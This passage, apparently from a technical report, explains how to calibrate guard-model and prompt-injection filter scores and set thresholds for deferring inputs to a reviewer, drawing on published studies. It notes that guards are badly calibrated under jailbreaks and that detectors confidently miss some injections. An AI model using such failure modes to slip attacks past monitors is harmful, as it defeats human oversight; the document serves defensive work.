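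With more data, the methods can perform almost equally well. Guo and colleagues calibrated a two-class sentiment model on 872 held-out sentences from film reviews. Temperature scaling reduced the model's ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.65%. Histogram binning, which divides the scores into fixed bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, reduced it to 1.93%. Versions of Platt scaling with more parameters did no better than temperature scaling on this task.

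These figures for held-out inputs are too low for a safety filter, because a random sample of 1,000 emails contains only about ten attacks. Ten attacks are enough to fit a single temperature roughly, but isotonic regression would base nearly all the upper steps of its curve on those ten emails.

### Plateaus in the review queue

Isotonic regression fits a step function, which gives all raw scores on the same step the same calibrated value. A threshold can't separate those scores, so the deferral rate changes in jumps.

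Suppose that 500 of the email filter's 800 daily deferred inputs sit on one plateau at the bottom of the band, and that 20% of those 500 are attacks. If the held-out sample has 200 inputs in that range, the plateau's fitted value has a standard error of about 0.028, and the next refit could as easily put it at 0.19 as at 0.21. At 0.21, the filter defers all 800 inputs. At 0.19, it defers 300 and allows the other 500, including about 100 attacks, even though neither the traffic nor the network has changed. A manager with time for 600 reviews also can't get a queue of that length, because every threshold defers either at least 800 inputs or at most 300.

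The simplest solution is to set the thresholds on the raw logits, which preserve the original ranking, and use the isotonic values only as probability estimates.

### How temperature widens a fixed band

With thresholds fixed at 0.35 and 0.65, as in GuardChain, the filter defers an input if its corrected logit z/T lies within 0.62 of zero, and therefore if

|z| < 0.62T.

At temperature T, a filter with lower threshold l and upper threshold u defers inputs whose logits fall between T·log(l/(1−l)) and T·log(u/(1−u)). This range is five times as wide at T = 5 as at T = 1.

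| Temperature | Deferred logits | Deferred raw scores |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.62 to 0.62 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 2.7 | −1.67 to 1.67 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 5 | −3.10 to 3.10 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| 9 | −5.57 to 5.57 | 0.004 to 0.996 |

The temperatures 2.7 and 9 come from Hu's test of six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. They were the lowest and highest temperatures needed to calibrate the models. Scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose temperature was 9, an item with a raw score of 0.99 would fall within the band from 0.35 to 0.65 after scaling.

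How much the queue grows depends on how many inputs score in the added range. Many guard models assign confidence above 90% to most of their predictions, so a temperature of 2.7 might add few inputs, while a temperature of 9 might add many. Temperature scaling doesn't change scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their logits are infinite.

An engineer could have produced the same wider band without calibration by moving the raw thresholds to 0.004 and 0.996. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, and that order determines whether the extra reviews catch attacks. Hu tested the ordering by deferring the least confident half of the items. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the half that wasn't deferred. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32% to 24.7%, although OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking.

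Temperature scaling shrinks every logit in the same proportion, so the inputs nearest to 0.5 stay the same. Platt scaling's intercept moves the centre to a raw logit of −b/a. In the table of ten inputs, the four nearest to 0.5 are inputs 2 to 5 on the raw scores and inputs 4 to 7 after Platt scaling. A filter that always defers the most uncertain 40% would therefore send reviewers two benign inputs in place of two attacks. (The two attacks now score 0.85 and 0.73, so a cut at 0.5 blocks them.)

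Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that, for any number of classes, temperature scaling is the only linear function of the logits that never changes the predicted class. With two classes, this is true because az + b has the same sign as z for every z only if b is zero and a is positive.

### Correcting for how common attacks are

Calibration holds only for a particular mix of inputs. Safety benchmarks often contain about as many harmful items as benign ones, while 1% of the email filter's inputs are attacks.

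Suppose a filter is calibrated on a sample of half attacks and half benign emails, and it gives an email a score of 0.9. Among sample emails with that score, there are nine attacks for every benign one. The real traffic has 99 benign emails for every attack, so among real emails with that score, there are nine attacks for every 99 benign ones. The chance that the email is an attack is therefore 9/108, or about 0.08.

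In logits, the correction is a constant. If attacks made up a share π₀ of the calibration sample and make up a share π of the traffic, then

corrected z = z + log(π/(1−π)) − log(π₀/(1−π₀)).

Going from a half to 1% subtracts 4.6 from every logit.

| Score calibrated on 50% attacks | Chance if 10% are attacks | Chance if 1% are attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
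| 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.9975 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

An engineer who skips this step and sets the band at 0.2 to 0.8 gets a much stricter policy than intended. The filter blocks any email with more than about a 4% chance of being an attack and defers those between 0.25% and 4%. To get the intended policy on the uncorrected scale, the engineer would need thresholds of 0.96 and 0.9975. Thresholds set by rank on real traffic need no correction, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the scores.

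The correction assumes that only the proportions differ, but benign emails in the traffic often don't resemble the benign items in the sample. In some benchmarks, the benign half is made up of harmless questions that sound dangerous, whereas most real emails are closer to the parcel question. If a benign email in the traffic is only a tenth as likely to score around 0.9 as a benign item in the benchmark, there are nine attacks for every 9.9 benign emails at that score. The chance of an attack is then 0.48, so the correction to 0.08 was much too large. Using a labelled sample of real traffic avoids the problem. Platt scaling fitted to such a sample learns the right shift without a separate correction, but temperature scaling can't because it has no intercept.

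Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) make the assumption about proportions explicit in *Safety Reconstructed*. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates the text's log-likelihood under the unsafe label and under the safe label, and uses the first minus the second as its logit. By Bayes' rule, the sigmoid of this logit is the probability that the text is unsafe if half of all inputs are unsafe. They keep the threshold at 0.5 in their tests, partly because the real proportion is often unknown. A team that knows the proportion could add the constant above.

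Class weighting distorts scores in a similar way. Because attacks are rare in training data, developers often count each one several times over in the loss. With a weight of w on attacks, a well-fitted model's odds are w times the true odds:

s/(1−s) = w · p/(1−p).

When 1% of the training emails are attacks and each attack has a weight w of 99, an email with a 1% chance of being an attack scores 0.5, as it would if the model had trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless emails. Repeating the attacks in the training set has the same effect. Subtracting log w from each logit corrects the scores.

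### Reading a probability from a language-model guard

Many guards are language models whose verdict is a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, by Hongfu Liu and colleagues, obtains a score from the logits that the model gives these two words before it outputs one of them. Ignoring every other word in the vocabulary, the attack probability is

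p = e^u / (e^u + e^s),

where u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe". The guard's own logit z is therefore u − s, and every method above applies to it.

The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. Hu had each model give a number from 1 to 10 along with its verdict. These stated confidences were better calibrated than the word probabilities for all six general-purpose models. OLMo's ECE was 0.040 with stated confidence and 0.127 with word probabilities, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.189 and 0.368. But the word probabilities were better at placing errors among the least confident answers, also for all six models. They are therefore the better signal for choosing what to defer, and temperature scaling can correct their values. A ten-point scale also gives many answers the same score, as isotonic regression does. Some commercial interfaces hide word probabilities, so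 Hu could record only stated confidence for GPT-5.4 mini.

Both numbers depend on how the prompt is written. Hu asked four models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass, then swapped the letters. In four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed the model's main error from false alarms to missed harmful items, or the reverse. A calibration function fitted with one prompt may be useless with another, so the team should refit it whenever the wording changes.

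### Tests on guard models

Liu and colleagues, whose work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, ran the widest test of post-hoc calibration on guards. They took nine models released in 2023 and 2024 and twelve benchmarks, seven made up of prompts, four of a language model's replies, and one of jailbreaks together with the replies they produced. Besides temperature scaling, they tried two methods that need no labels:

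- *Contextual calibration* gives the guard a blank input, a single space, and treats any leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. It divides the guard's probabilities on real inputs by those on the blank one.
- *Batch calibration* divides by the average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

With two classes and the results rescaled to add up to one, both methods add a constant to every logit. This can shift the scores but can't correct their spread, which is the only thing temperature scaling adjusts.

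The table gives the average ECE in per cent over the seven prompt benchmarks and the four reply benchmarks. Three of the guards judge only replies.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temp. | Context. | Batch | Replies: original | Temp. | Context. | Batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
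| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
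| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

None of these methods helps much. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts. It lowered the error for five of six guards, but by less than three points each, and raised WildGuard's by almost ten, so the average rose slightly, from 21.1% to 21.5%. For replies, temperature scaling helped eight of nine guards and lowered the average error from 21.3% to 19.8%.

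WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to all its logits, raising a harm score of 0.01 to 0.67. This shift increased WildGuard's ECE from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless, and reduced it almost to zero on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts.

Batch calibration has the opposite weakness. It treats any imbalance in the average score as bias and removes it, even when the imbalance is real. On the same two all-harmful benchmarks, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% and from 6.3% to 30.6%. If the email filter's scores correctly average 0.01, batch calibration adds 4.6 to each logit, which exactly reverses the correction for rare attacks. An email with a 1% chance of being an attack then gets a score of 0.5.

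Temperature scaling did poorly at least partly because of the data used to fit it. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other benchmarks. When they refitted the temperatures for three guards on only 100 examples from the training set of WildGuardMix, one of those other benchmarks, calibration error on its test prompts fell much further.

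| Guard | Original | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |

Hu obtained much larger gains, also by fitting and testing on halves of the same pool, but with general-purpose models rather than guard models. A hundred labelled examples from a filter's own traffic may well be more useful for calibration than several hundred from a public benchmark.

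Calibration was far worse under jailbreaks. On adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a collection of attacks, the six guards that judge prompts had an average ECE of 50.8%. Temperature scaling left it at 49.1%, batch calibration raised it to 54.2%, and contextual calibration lowered it to 43.9%. The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because HarmBench's prompts all try to elicit something harmful, so anything that raises every score will help. Five of the guards lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt, and contextual calibration raised their scores and lowered their ECE. Aegis Defensive leans towards "unsafe", so contextual calibration lowered its scores, and its ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%. On benign traffic, the five guards' higher scores would mean more false alarms.

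The guards were better calibrated on the replies to those jailbreaks, with an average ECE of 20.3% before calibration and about 18% after either temperature scaling or batch calibration. ECE varied widely with the language model that wrote the reply. Llama Guard 2's was 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. A single temperature can't suit both, and temperature scaling only lowered these to 5.3% and 36.5%.

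Newer guards are less badly calibrated, at least on ordinary benchmarks. When Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with models including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. They also measured the share of inputs each guard got wrong with over 90% confidence. This share is more useful than ECE for a cascade because such errors fall outside most uncertain bands. LLaDA-Guard did well on this measure and Qwen3Guard did much worse, even though Qwen3Guard ranked inputs better on average. However, the measure combines confident misses with confident false alarms, and calibration error can be far higher on attacks alone than on all inputs pooled.

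### Recalibrating a smoothed model

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang argued against combining label smoothing with post-hoc calibration, though both aim to reduce overconfidence. They found that networks trained to avoid overconfidence start out better calibrated but are harder to improve afterwards, and that an overconfident network can end up better calibrated than these networks after post-hoc calibration.

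Label smoothing makes a two-class filter hard to correct with a single temperature, partly because it compresses extreme scores more than moderate ones. With smoothing at 0.1, a perfectly fitted model's logits all lie between −2.94 and 2.94. Restoring the right logit takes a temperature of 0.90 for an input with a 40% chance of being an attack, 0.60 for one with a 1% chance, and 0.42 for one with a 0.1% chance, so no single temperature works for all three. At a temperature of 0.60, even an input with no chance of being an attack scores about 0.0075, so a filter that may allow only scores below 0.005 still has to defer or block everything.

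Solving the smoothing formula for p gives the exact probability only if the network fits perfectly, and it gives a negative probability when a real network scores below 0.05. Isotonic regression could learn how scores map to probabilities from enough held-out data, but it can't correct the ranking, which smoothing tends to make worse.

Müller and colleagues found a sign of the same loss in machine translation. Their smoothed model had a lower ECE than the one trained on hard targets, but a worse log-likelihood. Log-likelihood depends on how well a model tells inputs apart as well as on whether its confidence is right on average, so smoothing can improve ECE while making log-likelihood worse.

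A team with held-out labels therefore has good reason to train its first stage on hard targets and calibrate it afterwards. Smoothing needs no held-out labels, which helps if none are available when the filter first goes into service. But the team will soon need labelled data anyway to set the thresholds.

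## Deriving the two thresholds from the costs of error and review

Once the scores are calibrated, a team can work out both thresholds from what errors and reviews cost. The calculation goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, Chow's rule gives every error a cost of 1 and every rejected input a fixed cost d. If the classifier decides an input with attack probability p, its better guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1−p). It should therefore reject the input when

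min(p, 1−p) > d.

The band runs from d to 1−d, so a rejection cost of 0.2 gives the email filter's band of 0.2 to 0.8. At a cost of 0.5 or more the band is empty, because the expected cost of a random guess is no higher than the cost of a rejection. Work with a fixed rejection cost therefore assumes that it lies between 0 and 1/2, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes.

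Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold d. When d falls slightly, the newly rejected inputs are ones the classifier would get wrong with probability d. Widening the band therefore prevents fewer errors per additional rejection as d falls, from about 200 per 1,000 rejections at d = 0.2 to about ten at d = 0.01.

This rule needs two changes for a safety filter because allowing an attack usually does more harm than blocking a harmless email, and because the second stage also makes mistakes.

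### Unequal costs and a fallible reviewer

Let C_FN be the cost of allowing one attack, C_FP the cost of blocking one benign input, and C_R the cost of one review. The reviewer, which may be a person or a larger model, blocks a share a of the benign inputs it receives and allows a share b of the attacks. For an input with attack probability p, the expected costs are:

- allow: p·C_FN
- block: (1−p)·C_FP
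- defer: C_R + (1−p)·a·C_FP + p·b·C_FN

Setting the cost of deferring equal to the cost of allowing, and solving for p, gives the lower threshold:

lower = (C_R + a·C_FP) / ((1−b)·C_FN + a·C_FP).

Setting it equal to the cost of blocking gives the upper one:

upper = ((1−a)·C_FP − C_R) / ((1−a)·C_FP + b·C_FN).

With a perfect reviewer and error costs of 1, these reduce to C_R and 1−C_R, which is Chow's rule.

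Suppose blocking a benign email costs 1, allowing an attack costs 100, and a review costs 0.5. The band between the two thresholds then depends heavily on the reviewer.

| Reviewer | a | b | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Fallible | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0063 | 0.068 |
| Blocks nearly everything | 0.986 | 0 | 0.0147 | below 0 |

In the last row the upper threshold is below the lower one, so the band is empty. This reviewer never misses an attack, but it costs 0.5 per email and blocks 98.6% of the harmless ones. The team does better without it, using a single cutoff at the score where allowing and blocking cost the same, which is C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN) = 1/101, or about 0.0099.

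The next table gives the expected cost of each action for the three example emails.

| Email | p | Allow | Block | Defer: perfect | Defer: fallible | Defer: blocks nearly everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parcel question | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| Trainer's email | 0.40 | 40.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 1.09 |
| Forwarding instruction | 0.97 | 97.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 5.35 | 0.53 |

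With the fallible reviewer, the filter should defer the parcel question and block the trainer's email. The original band of 0.2 to 0.8 allowed the parcel question and deferred the trainer's email. Blocking can cost less than review even when most of the emails are legitimate. Of 100 emails that each score 0.40, about 40 are attacks, and the reviewer lets two of them through, at a cost of 200. Blocking all 100 costs only 60, because about 60 are legitimate.

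A general condition tells the team whether to have a second stage at all. As p rises from 0, the cost of the better of allowing and blocking climbs to a peak at the single cutoff and then falls. The cost of deferring is a straight line. If that line passes below the peak, there is a band around the cutoff, and if it doesn't, there is none. So a band exists only when

C_R < (1 − a − b) · C_FP·C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN).

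The last fraction is 0.99 in the example, so a perfect reviewer is worth using if a review costs less than 0.99, the fallible one if it costs less than 0.84, and the one that blocks nearly everything if it costs less than 0.014. If a and b add up to 1 or more, the reviewer isn't worth using even if review costs nothing. The fraction is always smaller than C_FP, so a review that costs more than one wrongly blocked email is never worthwhile, however much harm attacks do.

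Lan and colleagues found that their cascade had to defer over 90% of inputs to lower its false-negative rate to 1%, and that it still produced many false positives with every first stage they tried. They conclude that a team should evaluate the reviewer's behaviour together with the classifier's discrimination and calibration.

### What each edge of the band buys

Lowering the lower threshold catches more attacks by sending the reviewer inputs that the filter would otherwise allow. If the score is calibrated, it equals the fraction of inputs at that score that are attacks. Around a score of 0.2, a perfect reviewer therefore finds an average of one attack in every five extra reviews. Around 0.005, finding one attack takes an average of 200 reviews, which at a cost of 0.5 each cost as much in total as the attack they prevent.

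Raising the upper threshold sends the reviewer emails that the filter would otherwise block. This spares some benign emails but stops no additional attacks, and the fallible reviewer lets through one in twenty of the attacks it receives this way. Raising the threshold from 0.068 to 0.5 would therefore add review work and make the filter less safe.

A weaker reviewer narrows the band from both ends, and with these costs, missed attacks narrow it much more than false alarms do. If the reviewer misses 5% of attacks and never blocks a benign email, the upper threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.083, while the lower one rises only from 0.005 to 0.0053. If the reviewer instead blocks 10% of benign emails and misses no attacks, the upper threshold falls only to 0.44 and the lower one rises to 0.006.

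### Why the scores nearest 0.5 are often the wrong ones to defer

A common rule defers the inputs whose highest class probability is lowest. With two classes, these are the inputs that score nearest to 0.5. The best band for the fallible reviewer, 0.0063 to 0.068, doesn't contain 0.5. A symmetrical band that reached down to 0.0063 would also extend up to 0.9937, and the filter should block most of the attacks in that band without review.

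Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the measure that should replace nearness to 0.5. It is the expected cost of the best decision that the classifier can make alone:

r = min(p·C_FN, (1−p)·C_FP).

With a perfect reviewer, the filter should defer an input when r exceeds C_R, which again gives the band from 0.005 to 0.5. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as r has been called a "proper uncertainty score". The closeness of the filter's score to 0.5 gives that ranking only if the two errors cost the same. In the example, r is highest when the filter's score is 0.0099, so by this measure the most uncertain email is one with about a 1% chance of being an attack.

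One can also run the calculation backwards to see what costs an existing band implies. With a perfect reviewer,

C_FN/C_FP = (1 − upper)/lower.

The ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm is 1 for any band symmetrical about 0.5. GuardChain's band of 0.35 to 0.65 would therefore be right if the two errors cost the same and a review cost 35% as much as either.

That reading holds only if the scores are calibrated for the filter's own traffic, which the threshold formulas also assume. If 1% of the traffic is attacks but the scores were calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and benign emails, the fallible reviewer's band of 0.0063 to 0.068 becomes 0.39 to 0.88. So a band near the middle of the scale can be sensible if nobody has corrected the scores for how rare attacks are.

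A team that trained its first stage with label smoothing also has to convert the thresholds to the smoothed scale. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the fallible reviewer's band becomes 0.056 to 0.111.

Pooled calibration isn't enough either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that three released detectors scored the prompt injections they missed as almost certainly benign. An attack scored far below 0.0063 stays outside the review band even if the team has estimated every cost correctly.

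### When the reviewer's mistakes vary

The formulas treat a and b as the same for every deferred input. Suppose the reviewer misses 1% of the attacks in short emails and 9% of those in long attachments. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of attack, it still misses 5% on average, but the best band for short emails is quite different from the best band for long attachments.

| Input | b | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
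|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short emails | 0.01 | 0.0061 | 0.21 |
| Long attachments | 0.09 | 0.0066 | 0.040 |
| Average used for both | 0.05 | 0.0063 | 0.068 |

The average band blocks short emails that the reviewer would handle well, such as one scoring 0.1, and defers long attachments scoring 0.05 that the filter should block. Separate thresholds for the two groups solve the problem if the team knows the groups. If the error rates vary with the score itself, the cost of deferring is no longer linear in the score, and the scores worth deferring may not form a single band.

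Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out when a first stage's confidence is enough. They consider two classifiers and count all errors equally. The best rule defers an input when

P(second model correct) − P(first model correct) > c,

where c is the cost of running the second model. Deferring the inputs on which the first model is least confident gives the same results if ranking the inputs from least to most confident also ranks them from the largest difference to the smallest. One sufficient condition is that the second model's chance of error is the same on every input. Otherwise, the first model's doubt may say little about whether the second would do better.

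They demonstrate three ways in which confidence can fail:

- *A specialist second model.* The first model classified all kinds of ImageNet photographs, while the second had trained on every dog photograph but only 4% or 2% of the others. Deferral by confidence sent it many photographs of other things, which it handled badly.
- *Noisy labels.* They gave random labels to all training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The first model was unsure about these classes, but the second did no better, so deferring them wasted the budget.
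- *Distribution shift.* Both models trained on data in which some classes were rare and then faced a test set with equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and confidence didn't reflect this.

Each of these cases can also arise in a safety cascade. The second stage may have trained mostly on jailbreaks and be poor at detecting prompt injections. Both stages may be unreliable on emails that annotators disagree about. The small model may miss new attacks that the large one catches. But when both image models were general-purpose and trained on clean, balanced data, confidence worked about as well as the alternatives.

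### Learning when to defer

A team can train a model to decide what to defer instead of deriving thresholds from average error rates. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. Their training loss penalizes the system for the classifier's mistakes on inputs it keeps and the reviewer's mistakes on inputs it defers. Chow's fixed rejection cost is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every input.

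They tested the idea with simulated reviewers on two tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting patients' health. In one experiment, the reviewer had information that the model lacked but was unreliable on one group. On the reoffending data, for example, they flipped the reviewer's decisions on people below the average age with a probability of 30%. This made the reviewer less accurate than the model overall. Combining the two still gave the best results, with the learned rule deferring more of the cases on which the reviewer was reliable. A filter with two score thresholds couldn't defer selectively in this way, because it can't identify an input's group from its score.

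In their other experiments, Madras and colleagues used two thresholds, chosen by trying 1,000 random combinations. They drew lower thresholds from scores below 0.5 and upper thresholds from scores above it, so the deferred band always included 0.5. A safety team that copied this search could not find the fallible reviewer's best band, because its upper threshold is 0.068.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, build deferral into the classifier as an extra class. If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best policy defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They also give a loss for unequal costs:

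loss = −Σ (c_max − c_i) log s_i.

Here s_i is the probability the network assigns to action i, c_i is that action's cost on the training example, and c_max is the highest cost. With the costs used above, the loss would weight the three actions as follows.

| Training example | Allow | Block | Defer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack, reviewer blocked it | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Attack, reviewer allowed it | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0 |
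| Benign, reviewer allowed it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Benign, reviewer blocked it | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A high weight pushes the network towards that action. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if the network can represent any function and minimises this loss exactly, the action to which it assigns the highest probability has the lowest expected cost. The team then needs no thresholds, but it needs the reviewer's decisions on a broad sample of inputs, including many that the filter would normally decide without review.

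This sample can be expensive. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 images. Another 50,000 had correct labels but no human ones. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict where the human would err, used its predictions for the other 50,000, and then trained the deferring classifier. Together, the classifier and the human reached 96.3% accuracy. A baseline that modelled the two separately and chose the more confident one reached 95.1%.

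The advantage was smaller in the experiment closest to content moderation, which used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One simulated reviewer gave the correct label with probability 0.75 on tweets in African-American English and 0.9 on other tweets, and otherwise guessed at random. The learned system was 92.9% accurate, the baseline 92.4%, and a rule given the reviewer's exact error rates 93.2%. So a learned rule may improve very little on comparing confidences.

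Accuracy also didn't show how unevenly the errors fell on the two groups. With a reviewer who was equally good on both groups, the gap between the groups' false-positive rates was 0.03 for the reviewer and 0.226 for the classifier, but 0.449 when the baseline combined them. The bibliography of *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later extensions that cover several reviewers, attacks on the deferral rule, and limits on each reviewer's workload.

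Jitkrittum and colleagues tried an approach that requires less training because it leaves both classifiers unchanged. A small network takes the first model's probabilities as input and predicts how much the second model would improve on the first. This outperformed deferral by confidence in all three of their problem settings. However, when the specialist's training data included 8% of the photographs without dogs, its advantage was harder to predict, and the small network overfitted its own training data.

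The method also wouldn't transfer directly to an attack filter. A list of probabilities for 100 or 1,000 classes shows what kind of image the model predicts, but an attack filter has only two classes, so its list contains only p. The small network could therefore learn which scores to defer but not which kinds of input.

### SafeRoute, a learned rule for guard models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, avoid this problem by giving the deferral rule the small guard's internal representation of the text. Their small guard, the first stage, is Llama Guard 3 with one billion parameters, and their large guard, the second stage, is the version with eight billion. They ran both on labelled prompts and replies and marked an example as worth deferring only if the small guard was wrong and the large one right. They then trained a three-layer network, the router, to predict this mark. Because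 examples worth deferring are rare, they also trained it on seven paraphrases of each one.

On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An ideal router with access to the correct labels would reach 0.810 while sending only 5.09% of inputs to the large guard. It beats the large guard alone because it keeps the small guard's correct answers where the large guard would be wrong.

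Lee and colleagues then measured how well real rules identify the inputs worth deferring. Their main baseline used the large guard whenever the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeded 0.5 bits, which happens when the small guard's probability of "unsafe" is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The table gives the F1 score for choosing which inputs to defer, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Deferral rule | Large guard: Llama Guard 3 | Large guard: Granite Guardian 3 |
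|---|---:|---:|
| Entropy | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| Entropy after temperature scaling | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| SafeRoute | 0.496 | 0.527 |

Temperature scaling cannot change which inputs have the highest entropy, so the fall from 0.347 to 0.166 must come from keeping the cutoff at 0.5 bits while the scores changed. The same effect widens a fixed band. Part of SafeRoute's lead over plain entropy could therefore also come from a badly placed cutoff, and comparing the rules at equal deferral rates would show whether it does.

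SafeRoute was not the best method on every benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 0.350 and entropy scored 0.417. With Granite Guardian as the second stage, SafeRoute was faster on that benchmark and on HarmBench, but it improved safety F1 slightly less than some entropy-based rules.

A router of this kind can defer an input at any score, so it could catch some confident misses that no practical band would include. But it learns from past examples of the small guard failing, and Lee and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how representative those examples are. Their training labels also count a missed attack and a false alarm equally. A team that considers one of these errors 100 times worse than the other would have to weight the examples accordingly, or the router would use much of its deferral capacity to correct the less serious errors.

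The router's performance also depends on its input features. When Lee and colleagues replaced the small guard's representation with one from ModernBERT, a separate language model, the router overfitted severely. Adding the large guard's representation made the router more accurate, but also slower than running the large guard on every input.

### Setting costs when harm is hard to price

All of these methods except a fixed review budget need some idea of how much loss errors cause. That loss can vary widely, since one successful injection may do nothing while another may leak a company's inbox. In related work on decisions to accept, reject or defer, Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the losses a main difficulty. Franc and colleagues note that errors and reviews may be measured in different units, such as harm to customers and working hours.

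If the team doesn't know one of the costs, it can sometimes set a limit instead. It can fix the largest acceptable selective risk and defer as little as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's cost model: defer every input whose expected cost r exceeds some cutoff. The team may need to choose at random which inputs exactly at the cutoff to defer, which is another way to split the plateaus that isotonic regression creates.

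Limiting the number of reviews removes the need to estimate the cost of a review, because each limit corresponds to some value of C_R. *MOBA* (2019) points out that a model with such a limit needs only the costs of the two errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces the error costs as well, using two limits on rejection rates. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and that choice trades missed attacks against false alarms, just as setting the costs would.

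A team that can't assign these costs directly can often say how many harmless emails it would block to stop one attack, which gives C_FN/C_FP, and how many reviews it would pay for to stop one attack, which gives C_FN/C_R. Answers of 100 and 200 give the costs used above, and they imply that a review costs half as much as a wrongly blocked email. If the team finds that absurd, it should revise one of its answers before setting thresholds.

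The answers may still be badly wrong. The table shows how the thresholds move if the true cost of a missed attack is a tenth of the estimate or ten times as high.

| C_FN | Band, perfect reviewer | Band, fallible reviewer | Single cutoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.063 to 0.29 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.0063 to 0.068 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 to 0.5 | 0.00063 to 0.0079 | 0.0010 |

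A tenfold error in C_FN moves only the lower threshold if the reviewer is perfect, but it moves both with the fallible reviewer. In that case, the lower threshold changes by a factor of about ten in either direction, while the upper one rises about fourfold if C_FN is 10 and falls to about a ninth if C_FN is 1,000. For both values of C_FN, the new band hardly overlaps the old one, so almost all the emails sent for review would be the wrong ones.

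Suppose the true cost of a missed attack is 100. If the team assumes a cost of 10, it allows emails that score 0.03. About 30 of every 1,000 such emails are attacks, so allowing 1,000 costs about 3,000, whereas deferring them all would cost about 750. If the team assumes a cost of 1,000 instead, it blocks the same emails at a cost of 970, which is a much smaller loss.

But the higher estimate also makes the filter defer emails that score 0.002, and there may be far more of those. If 50,000 emails a day score about 0.002, allowing them costs 10,000 and deferring them costs about 30,500. So although overestimating harm costs less than underestimating it on each suspicious email, it can cost more over a day of mostly harmless traffic.

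## Choosing the width of the uncertain band on held-out data

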